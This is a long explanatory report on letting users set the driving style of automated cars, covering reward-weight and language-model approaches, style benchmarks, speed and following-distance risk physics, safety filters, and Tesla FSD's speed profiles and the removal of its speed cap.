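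The weights did change the driving. In 480 test drives, Surmann and colleagues moved one weight at a time through six levels and drew the others at random:

| Weight raised from 0 to 1 | Main effect on driving |
|---|---|
| Speed | Higher average speed |
| Comfort | Lower average speed and lower jerk |
| Aggressiveness | Stronger acceleration and higher jerk |
| Efficiency | Weaker acceleration, no significant change in speed |

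Every change in the table had a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the tests compared only the two ends of each range. Because the weights add up to 1, setting one to 1 makes the others 0, so each test compared one pure style with a random mixture of the other three. The results show that the sliders work in the intended direction, but not that equal movements produce equal changes.

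In one illustrated right turn, the speed setting reached about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h), while the comfort setting averaged about 2 m/s. Sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with comfort at full weight and 4.2 m/s² with aggressiveness at full weight, a difference passengers would feel.

The safety results are much weaker than the style results. The car completed an average of 57 per cent of the route in tests covering seven routes of 300 to 800 metres, ten separately trained networks and 540 combinations of weights. Per 100 units of time, it had 0.40 collisions with vehicles and 0.38 with other objects. The formulas suggest that a unit is one step of a tenth of a second, which would mean a collision roughly every 13 seconds. If the unit is a second, the car collided about once every two minutes. The research prototype crashed often in either case, although Surmann and colleagues call its driving performance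 robust.

The collision rates are also averages over all the weights, so they don't show whether the car crashed more often with aggressiveness at 1 than with comfort at 1. That comparison is needed to judge whether the core reward protects people who choose a sporty style.

The car also ignored traffic lights, which Surmann and colleagues left out of scope. The other simulated cars kept to speed limits, but nothing led the network to stop at red lights. Waiting might even have counted against it, because a drive ended after 20 seconds without progress. Cautious and hurried drivers behave especially differently at amber lights, so the tests leave out a common situation where a style setting would affect safety.

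### Requests in words

With four sliders, the user still has to translate "I'm late" into numbers. *From Words to Wheels* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to automate this translation, a system called Words2Wheels built around the language model GPT-4o. The user gives a command, and the language model searches a library of reward functions, each stored with a driving policy already trained on it. If none fits, the model writes new reward functions in code. The car uses the closest existing policy while the system trains new ones in the background, and switches to a new one if it fits the command better.

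This keeps the language model out of moment-to-moment driving, where its delays and errors would be most dangerous. But the language model can change the whole reward, including any part that discourages collisions, and a new style isn't available until a training run finishes.

Han and colleagues tested the system only on following another car, using drone recordings of German motorways. Ten volunteers watched pairs of clips, one from Words2Wheels and one from the IDM, and chose the better match for commands such as "Safety first. I have plenty of time." They preferred Words2Wheels in 72 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, the IDM in 9.2 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. The IDM was a weak baseline, since Han and colleagues don't describe adjusting it to each command. An IDM with a longer time gap for "safety first" would have better tested whether the language model adds anything.

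Han and colleagues judged the generated reward functions reasonable for 34 of 40 commands (85 per cent). The language model misinterpreted "You are allowing a large gap with the vehicle in front", a complaint most people would understand at once. In a separate test, the system reused a style it had stored for poor visibility at dusk when a user mentioned rain, haze or fog, but not snow. When told to drive aggressively, the car went faster but kept a longer time gap than expected, possibly because the language model gave that measure little priority, an error that a button for setting the time gap would avoid.

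### Instructions combined with a driver profile

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines short-term requests with a long-term profile of the driver. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove twenty scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

From this material the system learns a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents a driver's habits. One network turns the questionnaire into a list, and another turns a stretch of driving into a list of the same length. Training brings the two lists together when they come from the same person and pushes them apart when they don't. For driver $m$, the loss is

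$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_p^m,\,z_b^m)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_p^j,\,z_b^m)/\tau}}$$

where $z_p$ is a profile's list, $z_b$ is the driving's list, "sim" measures how closely they point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates near matches. This is the Bradley–Terry idea from STAGE extended to more than two contestants: given some driving, the network must pick its driver's questionnaire out of the whole group.

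When the car drives, the embedding comes from the questionnaire alone, so a new user can get a personal style without recording any driving. This relies on people with similar answers driving alike. A cautious young commuter, for example, may get the style of other young commuters.

Drive My Way adds this profile and the user's current instruction to SimLingo, an existing model that takes in camera images and text and plans a path. The plan gives a basic speed and steering command, and a further part of the network adjusts both to suit the user. Wang and colleagues trained the adjustment with the reward

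$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety reward is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed its motion. The efficiency reward depends on how close the car's speed is to a preferred value, and the comfort reward depends on whether steering and acceleration stay within limits.

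During training, the language model GPT-5 proposed the weights, preferred speed and thresholds for each instruction and scenario, within upper bounds for each style, and experts reviewed the results. On the road, an instruction such as "I'm in a rush" would go into the trained network as text, without a table of weights being consulted.

In Wang and colleagues' system, an aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and also lowers the time-to-collision threshold, so the definition of a safe margin changes with the style. Surmann and colleagues instead hold the penalty for collisions constant across styles. Wang and colleagues' choice is more realistic, since hurried drivers do accept smaller margins, but it means that anyone who asks for speed is also asking for less safety.

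The effect is visible on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult CARLA scenarios. Wang and colleagues compared Drive My Way with the original SimLingo and with a version of Drive My Way that used the same weights for every style. They ended each route at the first collision.

| System | Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Mean speed | Distance to car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |
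| Drive My Way | Neutral | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |
| Same, fixed weights | Aggressive | 71.0% | 7.9 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Same, fixed weights | Conservative | 71.1% | 7.8 m/s | 26.9 m |
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 65.8% | 7.7 m/s | 26.0 m |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 65.6% | 7.2 m/s | 29.1 m |

Drive My Way responded to instructions more strongly than either alternative, mostly by changing its speed. It failed on 32.6 per cent of routes when instructed to drive aggressively and 28.4 per cent when instructed to drive conservatively, so aggressive driving led to about 15 per cent more failures. The fixed-weight version did not show this difference, although it also loosened its time-to-collision threshold for aggressive instructions. The changed weights therefore seem to have caused both the clearer style and the extra failures. Wang and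 colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures and do not separate collisions from other failures, so the size of the effect on safety is uncertain.

The steps between styles are also uneven. Mean speed rose by less than 0.2 metres per second from conservative to neutral, and by 1.4 metres per second from neutral to aggressive. The training instructions came from only three styles, each expressed at three levels of directness, but a person may say "a bit faster" in many ways.

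The effect of an instruction depends on the driver's profile. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the speed of one driver's version of the car from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second, and its driving score fell from 95 to 84. Another driver's version went from 4.6 to 5.0 metres per second, and its score fell by only 2 points. The slower driver's "aggressive" car was still much slower than the faster driver's car without any instruction. That suits an owner who wants her usual driving with a little more urgency, but it would surprise someone who borrows the car.

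Wang and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, ten evaluators compared recordings of people's driving with the car's imitation of them and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The imitations of two drivers from the training data scored 8.7 and 8.3, and those of two drivers the system had never seen scored 7.8 and 8.0. Surmann's method, adapted for the comparison, scored between 3.5 and 6.2. In a separate test, they sorted drivers into groups by style and checked whether the car's driving fell in the right group. Drive My Way succeeded on 10 or 11 of 12 routes for each of the four drivers, and the adapted method succeeded on 3 to 7.

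These results are good evidence that the profile contains information about driving habits. They are weaker evidence about how well reward weights work as a control, because Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from each driver's past speed and comfort, whereas Surmann and colleagues designed theirs for a person to set and correct. The evaluators also judged how closely the car's driving resembled the driver's, and a driver may not want a car that copies her.

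In the other study, five evaluators watched clips of conservative, neutral and aggressive driving and scored each from 0 to 10. Drive My Way scored higher than SimLingo throughout, but the scores combined how well the car followed the instruction with how comfortable, efficient and safe it seemed. Personal taste clearly influenced them. For overtaking, one evaluator gave the conservative clip 9.1 and the aggressive one 7.4, while another gave them 7.7 and 9.3, which would be hard to explain if the scores measured only how well the car followed the instruction.

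### Scoring whether a car follows a style

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to score driving style automatically. The StyleDrive benchmark by Hao and colleagues labels driving as aggressive, normal or conservative, and changes three parts of an existing driving score to suit the label.

It raises the comfort limits on acceleration and jerk by 20 per cent for aggressive driving and lowers them by 20 per cent for conservative driving. For time to collision, a planned path passes if any predicted collision is at least 0.8 seconds away in the aggressive case, 1.0 in the normal case and 1.2 in the conservative case. A path with a predicted collision in 0.9 seconds therefore passes only in the aggressive case, so equal scores for an aggressive and a conservative car do not mean that they are equally safe.

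For progress, the benchmark compares the distance the car covers in 4 seconds with the distance the human driver covered:

$$S = \max\left(1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d_{\text{car}}-d_{\text{human}}}{\text{Ref}}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

The tolerance, Ref, grows from 3 to 7 metres with the length of the human's path. If the human covered 30 metres, Ref is 6, and a car that covered either 27 or 33 metres scores 1 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. The score therefore depends on how closely the car matches one recorded drive, and driving too fast lowers it as much as driving too slowly.

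The combined score is not very sensitive to style. In Hao and colleagues' fixed-style test, the planner scored 84.10 with the correct label for each scene and 83.90 when always set to conservative. They explain that the comfort and time-to-collision parts of the score don't penalize a car for being too smooth or too safe. The 0.2-point gap understates the difference a passenger would notice after asking for brisk driving and getting slow driving. The score also inherits the faults that Zheng and colleagues found in the labels.

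*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the three labels and treats every driver as a separate style. For its benchmark, Person2Drive, 50 people each drove four one-kilometre routes in CARLA, two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. The repetition lets the researchers distinguish a habit from a chance event.

They describe each drive by the ten measures that vary most between drivers, adjusted separately for each route so that motorway speeds don't count as aggressive. They compare two sets of drives using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The similarity score is 1/(1 + MMD), so a perfect match scores 1. Drives by the same person averaged 0.941 and drives by different people averaged 0.681, which shows that the score reflects individual habits.

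Dong and colleagues' personalization achieved little. The driving model's average similarity to its intended driver was 0.665 before any adjustment and 0.680 after they fine-tuned it on that driver's recordings. This closed about 5 per cent of the gap to the driver's own consistency. If the figures are directly comparable, the personalized car resembled its intended driver no more than another randomly chosen driver did. Models fine-tuned on broad groups of aggressive, normal or conservative drivers scored 0.61 to 0.62, lower than the model with no personalization.

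Even so, 76 per cent of 50 participants preferred the personalized car on one route and 72 per cent on another. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice the improvement in style. But fine-tuning also raised the driving score on the researchers' own routes from 58 to 70, so participants may simply have preferred the better driver. On the harder Bench2Drive routes, the personalized car succeeded only 15 per cent of the time.

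A similarity score rises when a car copies any of a driver's habits, including unsafe ones. Dong and colleagues' drivers differed noticeably in time to collision, especially on motorways, and a car could raise its score by copying a tailgater's margins. Neither benchmark tests what happens when a user changes the setting during a drive.

### How the constructions compare

In the table below, style is separate from safety only if changing the style leaves the rules against collisions untouched.

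| Construction | Continuous? | Can the user predict the effect? | Dimensions | Is style separate from safety? | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGE | Yes | Direction only, and the same value can feel different in different scenes | One | No, one network learns both | Simulation |
| IDM parameters | Yes | Largely, because the time gap has a unit, though the parameters interact | About five | No, the time gap sets both the style and the safety margin | Simulation, compared with recorded traffic; similar time-gap settings are in use on the road |
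| Reward weights (Surmann and colleagues) | Yes | Direction only, for speed, acceleration and jerk | Four weights, three of them free | Partly, since the core reward stays fixed in training but guarantees nothing on the road | Simulation |
| Words2Wheels | No | Poorly, since the language model can misread a command | Open-ended text | No, the language model can rewrite the whole reward | Recorded data and people's judgements of clips |
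| Drive My Way | Not shown; training used three styles | Poorly, since the effect of an instruction depends on the profile | Open-ended text plus a driver profile | No, the instruction changes the safety threshold used in training | Simulation and people's judgements of clips |

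## What a faster or closer setting does to risk, and how software can limit it

Most of the aggressive settings described so far make a car drive faster, leave smaller gaps, or both. Some of the added risk can be calculated from physics, without crash data.

### Stopping distance

When an obstacle appears, a car covers some distance before the driver or the software reacts, and more while it brakes. For speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and steady braking $b$, the stopping distance is

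$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the speed doubles, the distance travelled during the reaction time doubles and the braking distance quadruples. The table assumes a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 7 m/s², to represent an alert driver on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13 m |
| 45 km/h | 12.5 m | 11.2 m | 24 m |
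| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 28 m |
| 55 km/h | 15.3 m | 16.7 m | 32 m |

Going from 30 to 45 km/h raises the speed by half and the stopping distance by 78 per cent. If a child steps out at exactly the distance in which the slower car can stop, the faster car has barely begun to brake when it hits her at 43 km/h. Going from 50 to 55 km/h adds only about 4 metres to the stopping distance, but in the same situation the faster car still hits her at 28 km/h.

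Software that detects the child and reacts in a fifth of a second shortens the distance the car travels before braking, but not the braking distance. If the software fails to detect her, the distance before braking depends on the driver's reaction time.

Better technology may make small differences in speed matter more. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, suggest that an older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while a car with stability control and brake assistance might just avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55.

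### Speed and deaths

The usual way to estimate how speed affects deaths is the power model, which Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, set out and tested. It relates a change in the mean speed of traffic on a road, from $V_0$ to $V_1$, to the number of fatal crashes:

$$\text{fatal crashes after} = \text{fatal crashes before} \times \left(\frac{V_1}{V_0}\right)^4$$

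If the mean speed rises by 10 per cent, the model predicts 46 per cent more fatal crashes, because 1.1 to the fourth power is 1.46. People often use the same exponent for deaths, although Nilsson found that the model underestimated the effect on deaths.

Later researchers estimated the exponent from before-and-after studies, many of which covered roads where the speed limit had changed. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) lists separate values for urban and rural roads.

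| Source | Roads | Exponent for deaths | Extra deaths if mean speed rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elvik | Rural roads and motorways | 4.6 | 55% |
| Elvik | Urban and residential roads | 3.0 | 33% |
| Elvik | All roads | 4.3 | 51% |
| Elvik and colleagues | All roads | 5.5 | 69% |

The urban exponent for deaths is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.5, so the data on urban deaths alone cannot rule out that speed has no effect. The urban exponent for all injury crashes is smaller but more certain, at 1.2, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7. The newest estimate for deaths, 5.5, is based on only 18 results.

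This table doesn't show how much risk a driver adds by raising her own car's maximum speed by 10 per cent. Her mean speed would rise by less than 10 per cent, because a higher maximum has no effect while she is stuck behind a lorry. The model also describes the mean speed of all traffic, whereas a change to one car mainly changes its speed relative to the others. Finally, the data come from people driving by hand, whose reactions differ from those of software.

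Still, faster individual drivers do seem to crash more often. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the same places. Risk rose with a driver's speed much as it does with mean traffic speed, though perhaps slightly less steeply. They accept the criticism that these studies did not control for differences between drivers. People who speed may also take other risks, which a car set to drive faster would not necessarily take.

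These exponents may not hold for very large increases in speed, because most of the studies behind them measured changes of only a few kilometres per hour. For an increase from 30 to 45 km/h, an exponent of 3 predicts 3.4 times as many deaths, and an exponent of 5.5 predicts 9.3 times as many. When Elvik and colleagues chained their estimates together, they found that a reduction from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which they considered implausible.

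The power model also predicts that a given percentage change in speed has the same effect whatever the starting speed. Elvik objects that a cut from 20 to 15 km/h cannot prevent the same share of fatal crashes as a cut from 100 to 75, because few crashes at 20 km/h are fatal. He prefers an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the difference in km/h. With the 2019 coefficient of 0.08 for deaths, going from 50 to 55 km/h multiplies deaths by $e^{0.4}$, or 1.5, and going from 100 to 110 multiplies them by $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2. If that model is right, a setting that adds a fixed percentage to the speed is most dangerous on fast roads.

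### A minimum following distance

The power model leaves out following distance, which an aggressive setting usually also changes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a minimum following distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres.

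The distance comes from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the one in front. The two must come to rest without touching, which requires a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

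or zero if the result is negative. The terms are as follows:

- $v_r\rho$ is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed $v_r$ during the response time $\rho$.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2$ is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time.
- The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, with $b_{\text{rear}}$ the weakest braking it is sure to apply.
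- The last term is the front car's braking distance from speed $v_f$, with $b_{\text{front}}$ the hardest braking expected of it. The formula subtracts this because the front car moves forward while it stops.

For example, two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, reaching 26 metres per second.

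| Term | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during response | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Extra from accelerating | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 84.5 m | 56.3 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **58 m** | **30 m** |

At this speed, a time gap of 1 second is 25 metres, which is too short under either assumption. The woman in the earlier example followed the lorry at 50 metres with her slider near its cautious end. That distance is enough if her car is certain to brake at 6 m/s², but not if the guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s². A car following at 25 metres may still avoid a crash in an emergency, because the front car may brake more gently than 8 m/s² or the rear car may brake harder than assumed.

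If the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never rear-ends the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the software also needs accurate figures for speed, distance and available braking. On ice, a car that assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² will calculate a gap that is far too short.

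### Checking the plan before the car carries it out

A planner that takes the style setting as an input may choose a gap that breaks such a rule. Wang and colleagues tested Drive My Way in scenarios where bad road conditions could make the car lose control. An aggressive instruction made the car keep a higher speed and try to get past quickly, while a conservative one made it drive more smoothly. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports 180 trials of Crisp-Drive, a system with three driving styles, on a real automated vehicle moving slowly. The average closest distance to an obstacle was 1.41 metres in the conservative style and 0.94 metres in the aggressive style, and the vehicle had seven collisions in total.

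A safety filter is software that checks a planned action against fixed limits and changes it if it would break them. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes such filters as a separate layer that alters an unsafe command as little as possible. Behind a planner with a slider, one could work like this:

1. The planner takes in the road scene and the style setting and proposes an action, such as closing up to 20 metres behind the lorry.
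2. The filter takes in the proposal and the positions and speeds of the vehicles nearby, but not the style setting.
3. From these it calculates the limits that apply at that moment, such as the RSS distance of 30 metres.
4. If the proposal is within the limits, the filter passes it on unchanged.
5. If not, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, so the car stops closing up at 30 metres.
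6. The car carries out the action, and the process starts again a fraction of a second later.

The filter can enforce a legal cap on speed offsets in the same way.

Putting safety into the reward, as Surmann and colleagues did with their core reward, makes dangerous actions less likely but cannot stop one on the road, as a filter can. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) compared the two approaches on a task that involved avoiding moving obstacles, not driving on a road. With 20 obstacles, the results were:

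| Safety in the reward? | Filter at run time? | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.4% |
| Yes | No | 15.6% |
| No | Yes | 10.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.8% |

The filter helped more than the reward, and using both worked slightly better than using either alone, but about one run in ten still ended in a collision. According to the paper, several limits can conflict when a machine can only brake or turn so hard, and a filter that acts in separate time steps and relies on an imperfect model of the machine will sometimes be wrong.

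### Recent tests on driving software

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to TransFuser v6, a learned driving model with no style setting, without retraining the model. The filter's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping margin modelled on RSS. Each rule limits either steering or a single number for throttle and brake, which runs from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full braking). If the model outputs 0.4 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3 and the steering stays as planned.

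In simulated tests designed around rare situations, the filter raised the success rate by 15 per cent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent, but the overall driving score did not change. Such scores normally fall with every collision, so some other loss, perhaps from slower or unfinished routes, may have cancelled the gain.

The filter relies partly on what the driving model detects. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) warns that a check built on a learned system's own predictions inherits that system's limitations. If the model misses a pedestrian, the check could miss them too. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this danger by also using radar to find solid objects, whether or not the model recognises them.

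A second test comes closer to a style setting. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that learns how much a passenger values speed, gentle acceleration and freedom from motion sickness. Collision risk keeps half of the total weight whatever the passenger prefers. A separate supervisor then checks the next 1.5 seconds of the plan. If the plan would take the car off the road or too close to another vehicle, the supervisor searches for a safe command that changes the speed and heading as little as possible. If it finds none, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest.

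The simulated passengers got noticeably different driving on a three-lane motorway, and the complete system had no collisions. The supervisor intervened in 1.6 per cent of time steps during learning, so the fixed weight on collision risk alone did not keep every plan within the limits. The planner had an important advantage in the test because it was given the exact position and speed of all nearby vehicles and predicted their movements with the Intelligent Driver Model, the same formula that moved them in the simulation. Human drivers are less predictable, and Mo and colleagues say their check is not a formal guarantee.

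A filter can also prevent collisions without always keeping the required distance. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compared filters for adaptive cruise control. One method had no collisions in 2,400 simulated episodes, but it failed to maintain the required following margin at some point in 270 of them.

### Do strict limits make a car too timid?

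Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, raised this objection themselves, warning that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. If $b_{\text{front}}$ were infinite, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example above, the minimum gap would grow from 30 to 69 metres even with strong rear braking. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep pulling into that gap, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it.

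Strict limits can also make different styles identical. If the filter requires a gap of 58 metres at 25 metres per second, all time-gap settings below 2.3 seconds produce the same driving. If it requires 30 metres, only settings below 1.2 seconds do. How much of the slider has any effect when the car is following another therefore depends on the designers' assumption about braking.

More precise limits are part of the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for robots that respond faster than people. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* argues that using the same worst-case distance on icy hills and dry, flat roads would produce a car few people want to use. The obstacle rule in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' filter covers only the planned path. A rule covering a fixed area ahead would make the car brake for parked cars at the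 kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends.

Training can also reduce how often a safety filter has to correct the driving. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes driving networks that collided on unfamiliar simulated roads and were then trained further with a filter switched on and a penalty for each correction. The share of actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the networks had not become safe merely by stopping.

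The other reply is that styles can vary within the permitted range. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) on a simulated icy road, using three language models in turn to interpret the user's requests. After an aggressive request, the car averaged 8.2 to 8.5 metres per second and was rated safe 99 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 to 7.7 metres per second and 96 to 100 per cent after a conservative request. The styles differed clearly without a loss of safety, but the car only had to keep to its lane. A request could also change how far from the centre the car was allowed to drift, so the limit itself was not entirely fixed.

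How much a driver in a hurry loses depends on which gap the filter limits. If it keeps the woman 50 metres behind the lorry when she would have accepted 30, she gets home 0.8 seconds later. Limiting the gap she needs to overtake can delay her much longer. If all the cars are doing 25 metres per second and the filter requires the full RSS distance both in front of her and behind, her 5-metre car needs an opening of 65 metres, or 2.6 seconds of traffic, with rear braking of 6 m/s². With 4 m/s², it needs about 121 metres, or nearly 5 seconds, and in heavy traffic she may stay behind the lorry for the rest of the trip.

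## Style settings in cars on sale and the rules on them

Most of the systems described so far have driven only in simulators, but Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to the public. It steers and controls speed on motorways and city streets while the driver watches the road, which makes it a Level 2 system. Owners have been able to choose its driving style since 2021, and Tesla has changed the options several times. One option, which lets the car exceed the speed limit by a margin, became a major obstacle to the system's approval across the European Union in 2026.

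### From a maximum speed to a temperament

Tesla's first three profiles were Chill, Average and Assertive. Not a Tesla App, a website that follows the company's software, described them when they appeared in a test version in 2021. In Chill, the car kept a longer following distance, accelerated gently, stopped completely and tended to stay behind a slowing car. In Average, it followed at a medium distance and might roll through some stops. In Assertive, it followed more closely, changed lanes more often to keep its speed up and stayed in the overtaking lane.

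By April 2025 the profiles were Chill, Standard and Hurry. Owners could also adjust what Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, calls the Max Speed Offset. This was the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit it had detected if it needed to keep up with traffic. While FSD was driving, the owner rolled a small wheel on the steering wheel up or down to change the maximum speed, and pushed it sideways to change the profile.

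The maximum speed setting capped the car's speed, and the profile determined how assertively the car drove within that cap. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, an offset of 20 per cent set the cap at 60 km/h. The car might spend more time near 60 in Hurry than in Chill and change lanes more often, but in either profile it would exceed 60 only if the driver raised the cap or pressed the accelerator. The cap worked like a simple version of the safety filters described earlier, with a limit that the driver chose.

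Version 14 of the software, which Tesla released in October 2025, merged the two settings. Rolling the wheel now changes the profile, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Tesla also added Sloth, which is slower than Chill, and Mad Max, which is faster than Hurry. The table summarizes the descriptions in the May 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
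|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit | No description |
| Chill | No description | Uses slower lanes and changes as little as possible |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent |

Only Sloth is described in relation to the speed limit, and none of the descriptions includes a number. The car also takes account of navigation data, the speeds of nearby vehicles, posted limits and past data from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce very different speeds relative to the limit on different roads. Fred Lambert, the editor of a news site on electric vehicles, found that Standard cruised at 111 km/h on the motorway, 11 per cent above Quebec's usual motorway limit of 100 km/h. On a Quebec road with a limit of 50 km/h, the same profile took him to 78 km/h, which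 is 56 per cent over.

A tester at Teslarati had a different impression of version 14.2.1. Each profile seemed to have a roughly fixed maximum speed, about 10 mph (16 km/h) over the limit in Hurry, and moving down a profile slowed the car drastically. Neither driver measured this systematically, and Tesla may have changed the software between their drives. Owners can't tell from the manual which account fits their car.

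The manual also no longer lists following distance among the things a profile changes. In 2021, following distance was one of the main differences between Chill and Assertive, with Chill leaving the longer gap. An owner who selects Hurry to save time can't learn from the manual whether her car will also follow more closely.

A driving profile has advantages over a maximum speed. A car that holds 50 when the surrounding traffic is doing 60 may annoy the drivers behind it and tempt them to overtake. With a profile, the software can adapt to changes in traffic or the speed limit without a new decision from the driver each time. But the driver loses the guarantee of a maximum speed, which she could check on the speedometer. Tesla could have offered both settings, since its earlier software did.

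### When the cap disappeared, and whether it will return

Reports disagree on when owners lost the speed cap. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026, but Tesla's own documents point to October 2025. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* reproduces the release notes for the first version 14 software (2025.32.8.5). According to these notes, the wheel now adjusts the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection". By March 2026, the newspaper columnist Magid was complaining about the loss in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*. The May 2026 manual has no offset setting.

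The July date may come from Lambert's article about his speeding ticket, which Electrek (2026) published on 20 July. The article renewed the argument about the missing control. Owners whose cars received version 14 later would also have lost the cap later.

Tesla does not intend to bring back max speed control in FSD. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, wrote on X that "Max speed control is an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that does more harm than good. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* quotes him as saying that Tesla is working on better ways to learn from users' behaviour what they want.

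The Porsche system described earlier shows that a car can learn from drivers' corrections, but it needed repeated trips over the same road. A cap works on the first trip through an unfamiliar town. A driver may also want a cap because she knows that her habits, or the software's, are too fast for a particular road, and a learned preference would only reflect how she usually drives.

Some owners have reported that FSD still obeys a general speed cap, which is a partial substitute. They can change the cap only while parked and can't set it below 50 mph (80 km/h), so it is useless in town.

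### Who answers for a speed the software chose

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla that was doing 64 mph (103 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. The driver said that FSD had been driving. According to SlashGear, the police replied on Facebook that anyone using driver assistance is "still legally responsible for operating your vehicle safely". On that view, he was responsible even if FSD had been driving, whichever profile he had chosen.

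Lambert's case is better documented. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, he says he switched FSD on to show it to two passengers. Less than two minutes later, a police officer's radar caught the car at 78 km/h in the 50 km/h zone. His dashcam video shows that FSD was active and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator. It doesn't show which profile was selected, so readers have only his word that it was Standard.

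Lambert accepts responsibility for the ticket, and he does not want FSD to follow every speed limit strictly. He objects that Tesla holds him responsible for the car's speed after removing the setting he controlled it with. With the old offset, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have stayed at about 65 km/h.

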